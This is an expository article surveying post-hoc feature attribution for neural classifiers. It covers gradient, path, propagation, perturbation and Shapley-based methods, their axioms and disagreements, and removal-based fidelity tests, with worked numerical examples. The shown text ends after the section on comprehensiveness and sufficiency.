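# Fidelity and intelligibility of post-hoc feature attribution for neural classifiers

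## What does a feature attribution say about a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "Labrador" or "acoustic guitar", film reviews into "positive" or "negative", or loan applications into "will repay" or "will default". A neural classifier uses a neural network, a stack of arithmetic layers whose weights, often millions of them, developers adjust on labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. The classifier can be very accurate, but nobody can tell from reading its weights why it labelled a particular photograph "Labrador". Feature attribution is one of the main ways researchers have tried to explain such decisions. An attribution method takes the trained classifier and a single input, and scores each feature of the input by how much it mattered to the decision. A feature is whatever unit receives a score,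 such as a pixel, a patch of an image, a word, or a column in a table.

The scores explain a number, and it matters which one. The last layer of the network computes a raw score for each class, the logit. Write S_c for the logit of class c. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each probability depends on every logit, so the probability of "Labrador" can rise only because the logit of "acoustic guitar" has fallen. An attribution for the logit can therefore differ from an attribution for the probability. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the logit as the output to explain, which is the usual but not universal choice.

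### Three examples

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced an attribution method called LIME and tried it on Inception, an image network from Google. The network's top classes for one photograph were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). LIME produced a separate attribution for each class and displayed it by keeping the patches that counted in favour of the class and greying out the rest. The guitar was acoustic, and the patches for "electric guitar" suggested that the fretboard was the source of the mistake. Other displays colour the whole image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention in which red marks features that raise the class's output and blue marks features that lower it.

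For text, a feature attribution is displayed by highlighting the important words in the passage. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. The highlighted words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. It was a spurious feature, meaning that it predicted the label in the training data but the user would not want the classifier to rely on it.

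When the input is a row in a table, such as a loan application, its attribution is a short list of numbers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure compares a refused applicant with the profile of an approved one and divides the gap between their scores among factors such as credit history. The scores are log-odds of default, which in a two-class network equal the difference between the two logits. As an invented example, suppose the applicant's log-odds are −0.4 (a default probability of 40%) and the approved profile's are −2.4 (8%). The gap of 2.0 might break down into 1.1 for credit history, 0.7 for existing debt and 0.2 for time in the current job. The bank would then give the largest items as its reasons for refusing the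 loan.

### Explaining afterwards, or building something readable

All of these scores are post-hoc, meaning that they are computed after training and leave the classifier unchanged. The alternative is to build a model that a person can read directly. Rudin (2018) argues for this alternative in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, using the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but a model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well and can be understood without an attribution. The argument is strongest for tables with meaningful columns like these. Rudin grants that a readable model is much harder to define for photographs.

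Rudin also holds that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the classifier everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original redundant. This argument applies to simple models that imitate a whole classifier. It is weaker against an attribution, which concerns a single decision and can be exactly true if its claim is narrow enough. A readable design does not guarantee a true explanation either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention, a component of language networks that assigns a weight to each word. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output.

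Post-hoc attribution for neural image classifiers goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which ranked the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the logit of a class. Close to any one photograph, a weighted sum of the pixels approximates the logit, and the weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. The size of each weight determines the pixel's rank. A single backward pass through the network, the operation already used in training, computes all the weights. Simonyan and colleagues called the resulting picture a saliency map and used such maps to locate objects in a 2013 contest. Their error was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, which was respectable for a network trained on class labels and never on locations. Earlier, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues,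 2009) had used derivatives of the class probability to explain other kinds of classifier. It also explained that the sign of a derivative gives the direction in which the probability moves when the feature increases, and the size gives the strength of the effect.

### Three claims a score can make

A derivative answers a rather particular question, namely what a tiny change in the feature would do to the output. Someone looking at a heat map may well have another question in mind. A score can stand for any of these claims:

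- The output is sensitive to the feature: a slight change in it would move the output at this rate. This is the derivative ∂S_c/∂x_i at the actual input.
- The feature contributed this much, relative to a baseline. The baseline is the input that stands for the features being absent, such as a black image. Scores of this kind usually have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the output minus the output at the baseline.
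- Removing the feature would change the output by this much. This is the output minus the output with that one feature set to its baseline value.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a forecast of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. If the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the forecast is 115,000 dollars. Sensitivity is the amount each extra dollar adds to the forecast, so the next dollar should go into the second investment, where it adds 10 dollars rather than 1.05. Contribution is the amount of the forecast that comes from each investment, which is 105,000 dollars for the first and 10,000 for the second.

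A feature's contribution equals the effect of removing it in a weighted sum, but not necessarily in a neural network. Suppose a review classifier outputs 1 if the review contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, and 0 otherwise. When both words are present, slightly changing or deleting either one leaves the output at 1. Yet the two words together account for the whole output, so if contributions must sum to the output (completeness) and the words are treated equally, each gets 0.5.

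| Claim | Investment x₁ | Investment x₂ | "superb" | "brilliant" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 1.05 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution (zero baseline) | 105,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removal effect | 105,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Ancona and colleagues observed the same thing in a real network that classifies handwritten digits. On an image of a zero, a contribution method gave high scores to the blank space in the middle of the digit, while a method that removed one pixel at a time did not. They then deleted pixels in order of their scores under each method. Following the one-at-a-time scores reduced the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the contribution scores had reduced it more. They suggest that the middle pixels matter together but hardly at all individually, in which case neither set of scores was wrong.

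An attribution with one number per feature cannot represent how features act in combination. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes an even simpler case of this problem. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and a constant, but a saliency map has only D scores to represent these D + 1 numbers. The paper builds on this to prove that no saliency map can satisfy both completeness and a weak form of the sensitivity claim.

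Contribution and removal effect also change with the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image among the common choices. If the baseline for the investor above is a neighbour who holds 100,000 dollars of x₁ and none of x₂, the contributions become 0 and 10,000, and the ranking flips again. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that authors should report them with the heat map.

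These scores are usually said to measure "importance", a word too broad to identify which of the claims is meant. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares importance with computability. Logicians came to trust the formal definition of computability because several independent attempts at it turned out to be equivalent. By contrast, methods that formalise "which features are important?" give very different answers, so they cannot all be capturing one idea. Bordt and colleagues infer that attributions lack a clear interpretation. That seems too sweeping for a score whose author states the claim behind it, but it is fair for a heat map presented without one. For Shanklin and colleagues, the missing information is how the scores will be used. The same scores can serve as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking,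 or as a way to pick out the top few features, and only the purpose determines which of these has to be correct.

All three claims are about the classifier, not the world. A high score for a short credit history does not show that a longer one would make the borrower more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey call confusing claims about the classifier with claims about the world a major source of misinterpretation.

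### True, convincing, understandable, useful

Fidelity, which much of the literature calls faithfulness, is how accurately an attribution describes what the classifier does. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Intelligibility differs from both. It is how well people can understand an attribution and draw correct conclusions about the classifier from it. An explanation is useful if people do some task better with it.

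An explanation can easily be intelligible, in a sense, without fidelity. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, give the limiting case, in which the "explanation" is the unmodified input. Anyone can understand a photograph of a handbag, but the photograph reveals nothing about the network that classified it. At the other extreme, *Explaining Explanations* (2018) observes that a full listing of a network's operations and parameters is always available and always exact.

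Ribeiro and colleagues argue that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, a user cannot grasp why the classifier made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

Plausibility can mislead more seriously, because people tend to believe a convincing explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation that sounds right but misrepresents the model's reasoning, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. Researchers can make the same mistake. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who grade heat maps by eye favour maps that match their expectations over maps that may be closer to the network's behaviour. That preference could hide a classifier's faults. "Posting" is an absurd reason for the newsgroup classifier to call a message atheist, but a method that highlighted "God" instead would have looked better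 and concealed the problem.

A useful attribution is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the classifier relied on.

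An accurate attribution can also mislead its reader. In an example from Rudin, the attribution maps computed for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same picture of a dog look essentially the same. Each map shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network does with them. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the network had recognised the dog for good reasons.

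Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers will probably never achieve perfect fidelity and want them to measure it by degrees, for particular tasks and kinds of input. Researchers have not yet settled how to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes fidelity as an open validation problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test relies on a proxy, and conclusions vary across tasks and models.

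### Who asks, and what they want to know

Developers want to find faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. Such a leak is very hard to spot in raw data but easy to spot when the ID number tops a list of attribution scores. Implausible attributions are therefore the most useful ones for finding faults, provided they accurately reflect what the classifier relies on.

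In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and an explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor deciding whether to accept the prediction can weigh this list against medical knowledge, but only if the list is short and the symptoms on it are the ones that influenced the prediction.

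Auditors often ask whether a classifier uses a particular feature, and a model that closely imitates the classifier can mislead them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model can reproduce the outputs of COMPAS while using different features. Matching outputs therefore cannot show whether COMPAS uses race.

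United States law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues cite the official interpretation of the rules, under which those reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The same interpretation offers two sample methods for choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, and the other compares the applicant with all applicants. Because these baselines differ, the two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

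European law puts more weight on intelligibility. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be concise or intelligible enough. The court added that it might be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. This information is closer to a removal effect than to a contribution. A list of contributions relative to an approved profile shows where an applicant fell short of that profile, but not whether correcting the largest item would have reversed the refusal.

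## How are attribution scores computed, and why do methods disagree?

Researchers have two basic ways to probe a trained classifier: they can take derivatives of its output, or they can delete parts of the input and run it again. Attribution methods differ in how they probe, where they probe, and how they turn the results into one score per feature. The differences are easiest to see on a function small enough to work out by hand:

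f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The function f is a continuous version of the review classifier that looks for "superb" or "brilliant". A network can compute f for these inputs with a single ReLU, a common unit that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, because f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

### Gradients

The simplest score is the derivative that Simonyan and colleagues used for their saliency maps:

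φ_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i

At (1, 1) the features sum to 2, above the cap of 1, so a tiny change in either feature does not change the output and both score 0. This problem is called saturation. Multiplying each derivative by the value of the feature (gradient × input) does not help here, since 0 × 1 is 0.

SmoothGrad averages the derivative over N noisy copies of the input:

φ_i = (1/N) Σ_n ∂S_c(x + ε_n)/∂x_i

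Each ε_n is random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging removes the speckle that appears in heat maps because a deep network's derivatives can change sharply between nearly identical images. With σ = 0.5, about 8% of the noisy copies of (1, 1) fall below the cap, where the derivative is 1, so both features score about 0.08. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is exactly the derivative of a smoothed version of the classifier. SmoothGrad therefore describes a slightly different function from the one that produced the classification. Some versions average the absolute values of the derivatives instead, and their result is not the derivative of any smoothed classifier.

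Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation change the backward pass by discarding negative signals at each ReLU. The resulting maps look sharper, but the scores are no longer derivatives of the classifier's output.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting derivatives all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

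IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, a program computes the derivatives at a series of blends between baseline and input, averages them for each feature, and multiplies each average by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example, the blends are (α, α). The two feature values sum to 2α, which stays below the cap until α = 0.5, so each derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each feature scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole output.

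Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They also used the method to find faults in a network that classified questions by answer type. The phrase "how many" scored highly for numerical answers, as it should, but "charles" scored highly for yes/no answers.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced Integrated Gradients, recommend a black image as the baseline for photographs. This is risky because the method multiplies each pixel's score by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. A black pixel therefore scores 0 even if the classifier relies on its being black. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. A variant called Expected Gradients averages over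 many baselines drawn from the training data.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε)] R_j, where z_ij = x_i w_ij

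Here w_ij is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by values near zero. Other versions of the rule treat positive and negative contributions differently. In the example, the ReLU is off at (1, 1), so it contributes nothing to the output and receives no relevance. The output comes entirely from the constant 1, and both features score 0. Gradient × input gives the same scores, as expected, since *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to it when a network's units are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are.

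*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's value with its value at the baseline. Its basic rule, Rescale, sets a unit's multiplier to the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the input of the example's ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and each feature scores 0.5. DeepLIFT avoids saturation with roughly the computation of one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs dozens.

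### Grad-CAM

Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids of numbers called feature maps. Each map records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works on the maps A^k of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

The first line averages map k's effect on the logit over the Z positions in the grid. The second adds up the maps, weighted by those averages, and keeps only the positive part, which is evidence for the class. The program then enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph, so Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs rather than speckled pixels. The smoothness does not indicate how precisely the network located the object. The scores do not generally add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey say that averaging over positions can make Grad-CAM misrepresent the prediction.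 HiResCAM, a later variant, skips this step.

### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion measures the removal effect of one feature, or of one patch of an image:

φ_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Deleting either feature of (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, so both score 0.

RISE deletes many features at once. It applies N random masks m_n, which leave each feature visible with probability p, and averages the outputs obtained while the feature was visible:

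φ_i = (1/(N·p)) Σ_n f(x masked by m_n) × m_n,i

The output is 1 whenever x₁ is visible, so x₁ scores 1 with enough masks, and so does x₂. These scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. If p were 0.5, a third feature that f ignored would score 0.75, the average output over all masks.

Related methods search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the output most. Any method that deletes features must replace them with other values, so it may run the classifier on inputs outside the training distribution.

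### LIME

LIME also deletes random sets of features, but then fits a simple model g to the outputs. Its objective has two terms:

g* = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ_z π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

G is a family of readable models, usually weighted sums of features, and the fitted weights are the attribution. Each z is a version of the input with some features deleted, and π_x(z) gives more weight to versions closer to the original, so L measures how poorly g approximates the classifier near x. Ω(g) penalises complexity, such as the number of features with non-zero weights. Minimising the sum trades fidelity against intelligibility, and the user sets how much weight each gets.

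The example shows how LIME balances accuracy against simplicity. There are four versions of the input, weighted equally: both features present, either one deleted, or both deleted. The best weighted sum that uses both features assigns 0.5 to each and has a total squared error of 0.25, because no weighted sum can reproduce the cap exactly. With one feature the error is 0.5, and with none it is 0.75. If LIME adds a penalty of λ for each feature used, it keeps both features when λ is below 0.25. When λ is above 0.25, it drops both and the explanation is empty.

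The choice of π_x matters as much. If there is no penalty and the weights are 1 for the full input, 0.5 for each single deletion and 0.1 for the empty input, each feature scores 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though the classifier is the same. The number of features is also only a proxy for intelligibility, based on the assumption that people understand shorter lists better.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

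Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let N be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. Then:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

The formula scores each feature by the average change it makes when the features are added one at a time in random order. In the example, whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. The two possible orders are equally likely, so each feature scores 0.5.

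An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP approximates it by fitting a weighted sum to randomly masked inputs, as LIME does, but without a complexity penalty and with particular weights. A mask that leaves s of the d features present gets the weight

π(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. Fitted to every possible mask, and with the scores forced to satisfy completeness, the sum has exactly the Shapley values as its weights.

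Shapley values depend on how "absent" features are defined. The interventional version replaces absent features with values from a baseline or from other data, regardless of the features still present. The conditional version averages over the values that the absent features tend to take given the ones present. Suppose a classifier outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two columns are always identical in the data. Interventional Shapley values give x₂ no credit, while conditional ones give it half because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Someone checking whether a lender's classifier uses a forbidden column could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which version they use.

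### The example side by side

| Method | Score of each feature | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | What would a tiny change in this feature do? |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 0.5) | 0.08 | What would a tiny change do, on average, at inputs near this one? |
| Occlusion | 0 | What would the output lose if only this feature went missing? |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | How much did this feature add as all features rose together from the baseline? |
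| Shapley values | 0.5 | How much does this feature add, on average, if features arrive in random order? |
| LIME (equal weights, no penalty) | 0.5 | What weight does this feature get in the best simple imitation? |
| RISE | 1 | What is the average output while this feature is visible? |

Every number in the table is correct, but readers can mistake what one score measures for something else. For example, they might take the gradient's 0 to mean that the classifier ignores the feature, or take 0.5 to mean that deleting the feature would halve the output.

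Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero unless both features change from the baseline. They concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

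### What changes for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language systems and many image classifiers, represent each word or image patch as a list of numbers called an embedding. Methods based on derivatives score each of these numbers separately, so a program has to add up the scores within an embedding to get one score per word or patch. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text. No real word has this embedding, but they defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

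Transformers also contain attention weights, which control how much each position draws on every other. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2, where A holds a layer's attention weights and the identity matrix I represents the information that bypasses attention. Rollout leaves out the rest of the network's computation, whereas transformer versions of LRP pass relevance back through both the attention and the other components. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP need only inputs and outputs, so they work on transformers unchanged.

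### What the axioms secure

Sundararajan and colleagues did not think experiments could settle which method was best. When a test goes badly, the fault may lie with the attribution method, with the classifier, or with the artificial inputs used in the test. They argued instead from axioms, properties that any good method should have:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline.
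- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom gives 0 to any feature that the function ignores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions.
- Linearity: if a classifier is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that this suits classifiers that combine the votes of several models.

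Plain gradients violate sensitivity when a network saturates, and DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues prove the second violation with two small networks that both compute max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) for non-negative inputs but subtract the 1 at different stages. At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

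Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these axioms. Among methods that add up derivatives along a single fixed path, it is also the only one that always treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) develops similar arguments. But Shapley values are also provably unique, given completeness, symmetry, linearity and a zero score for features that add nothing. Both theorems can be true because each applies only to a predefined class of methods, so they can't be used to choose between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

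The axioms also leave a lot unspecified. Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so 1 and 0 would satisfy it in the example as well as 0.5 and 0.5. None of the axioms determines the baseline. The rule about ignored features depends on what v(S) means, so conditional Shapley values can satisfy it within the game and still credit a column that the classifier never uses. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that reach the same outputs by different internal routes. That is acceptable if fidelity means accuracy about input and output, but less so if it means accuracy about the reasoning process, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address the network's logic or the interactions between features, and later proofs show that completeness and linearity do not guarantee that an attribution is useful.

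### One recipe with different neighbourhoods

The newest surveys examine the choices that underlie attribution methods. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, sort the methods into seven families by formula: modified gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, layer-by-layer propagation, perturbation, searches for an influential subset, local imitations such as LIME, and attention. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reduce the differences between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing relevance back.

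Deng and colleagues also describe a result that covers 14 methods, including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and Shapley values. They split the output into the effects of single features and the effects of interactions between them, and treat each method as a rule for dividing these effects among the features. In the example, each feature on its own adds 1, and the interaction is −1 because together they add 1 instead of 2. Occlusion assigns the whole −1 to each feature, which leaves each with 0. Shapley values assign half of it to each, which leaves each with 0.5. If a classifier had no interactions between features, these two methods would agree.

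Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a different unification. They show that eight popular methods all fit a weighted sum g to the classifier f over some neighbourhood of the input:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over random changes ξ

The methods differ only in the random changes and in the loss ℓ, which measures the mismatch between f and g.

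| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise added to the input | Derivatives |
| SmoothGrad | Moderate noise added to the input | Derivatives |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Derivatives |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Derivatives |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Outputs |
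| LIME | Random masks, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

(The eighth, C-LIME, uses the same noise as SmoothGrad but matches outputs.) Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit the scheme.

Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between the classifier and the best possible simple model. In the running example, scores of 0 and 0 describe f perfectly around (1, 1), where it is flat, but predict an output of 1 at (0, 0), where the output is 0. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are right at both of those points but predict 0.5 at (1, 0), where the output is 1. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further and argues that a single attribution reveals nothing about a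 complex classifier's decision function without a guarantee that the function is simple or the explanation is stable nearby.

To test their account, Han and colleagues explained predictions for 100 test cases from each of two tabular datasets, one on national life expectancy and one on home-equity loans. Gradients and SmoothGrad formed one cluster, and Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion formed another. The second cluster was better at identifying which features mattered when the researchers set features to zero, but gradients and SmoothGrad were better when the researchers added noise instead. A fidelity test can therefore favour a method simply because both make the same kind of change to the input.

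On a linear model, gradients and SmoothGrad recover the true weights, whereas methods such as Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, which is the feature's contribution relative to a zero baseline. Han and colleagues recommend gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous data because they recover the weights, but a method that returns contributions instead has not failed.

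### Disagreement in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies to find out how often disagreement between attribution methods matters in practice. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since 24 thought the numbers were not comparable across methods. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

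Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures, such as the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common and the share that also have the same rank. They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, on four datasets:

- On a network trained to predict COMPAS risk categories from seven features, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but there was strong disagreement across these pairs. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the rankings of the features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants.
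- On a news classifier, with k = 11 words, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words.
- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large image segments very similarly (a correlation of 0.90). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The function-approximation account predicts the COMPAS pairs, so much of this disagreement comes from comparing methods that measure different things. Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that disagreement is informative about the classifier only if both methods use the same baseline, definition of absence, path and distribution of altered inputs. They advise researchers to check that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, and to measure how much of the gap is sampling error, before reporting a disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023)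 instead trains the classifier so that different methods agree on it. Agreement doesn't guarantee fidelity, though, because two methods can miss the same thing. In the running example, gradients and occlusion agree perfectly, but neither reveals that the two features together produce the whole output.

When explanations disagree, users tend to choose by a method's reputation or their own intuition rather than by working out which question they are asking. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the comparisons that included it and gradient × input in 7.0%. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched the participant's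 intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tables (23%). Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, which are not necessarily faithful. Of the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring something such as fidelity.

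## How is fidelity measured by removing features?

Most tests of fidelity assume that removing a feature that mattered to a decision should change the output. A tester removes features according to their attribution scores, runs the classifier again, and checks whether the output changes as the scores imply. This approach is appealing because the tester does not need to know the correct attribution in advance. Some earlier tests compared attributions with regions or words that people had marked as important. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) object in *F-Fidelity* that what people mark may differ from what the classifier uses.

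### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the class after each step. If p_k is the probability after k of K equal steps, the deletion score is the area under the resulting curve:

Deletion = (1/K) Σ_k (p_{k−1} + p_k)/2, for k from 1 to K

Suppose an image consists of four patches, and a tester removes them one by one:

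| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Lowest score first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The first row gives (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.075)/4, or about 0.29, and the second gives about 0.64. Lower is better, because a good ranking makes the probability drop sharply early on.

The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches, highest score first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If insertion and deletion use the same baseline, inserting the highest-scoring patches first produces the same images as removing the lowest-scoring patches first, in reverse order. The insertion results are therefore the second row of the table read from right to left, with the same area of 0.64. In practice the results can differ because insertion often starts from a blurred image,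 while deletion often replaces patches with black.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work with text usually measure the same two things under other names. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, define them for a set R of top-scoring words in a text x, where p is the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text:

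Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without R))

Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R alone))

Higher is better for both. If the four patches were four words, removing the top word would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, so its comprehensiveness would be 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The top word alone would give a probability of 0.50, so its sufficiency would be 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60.

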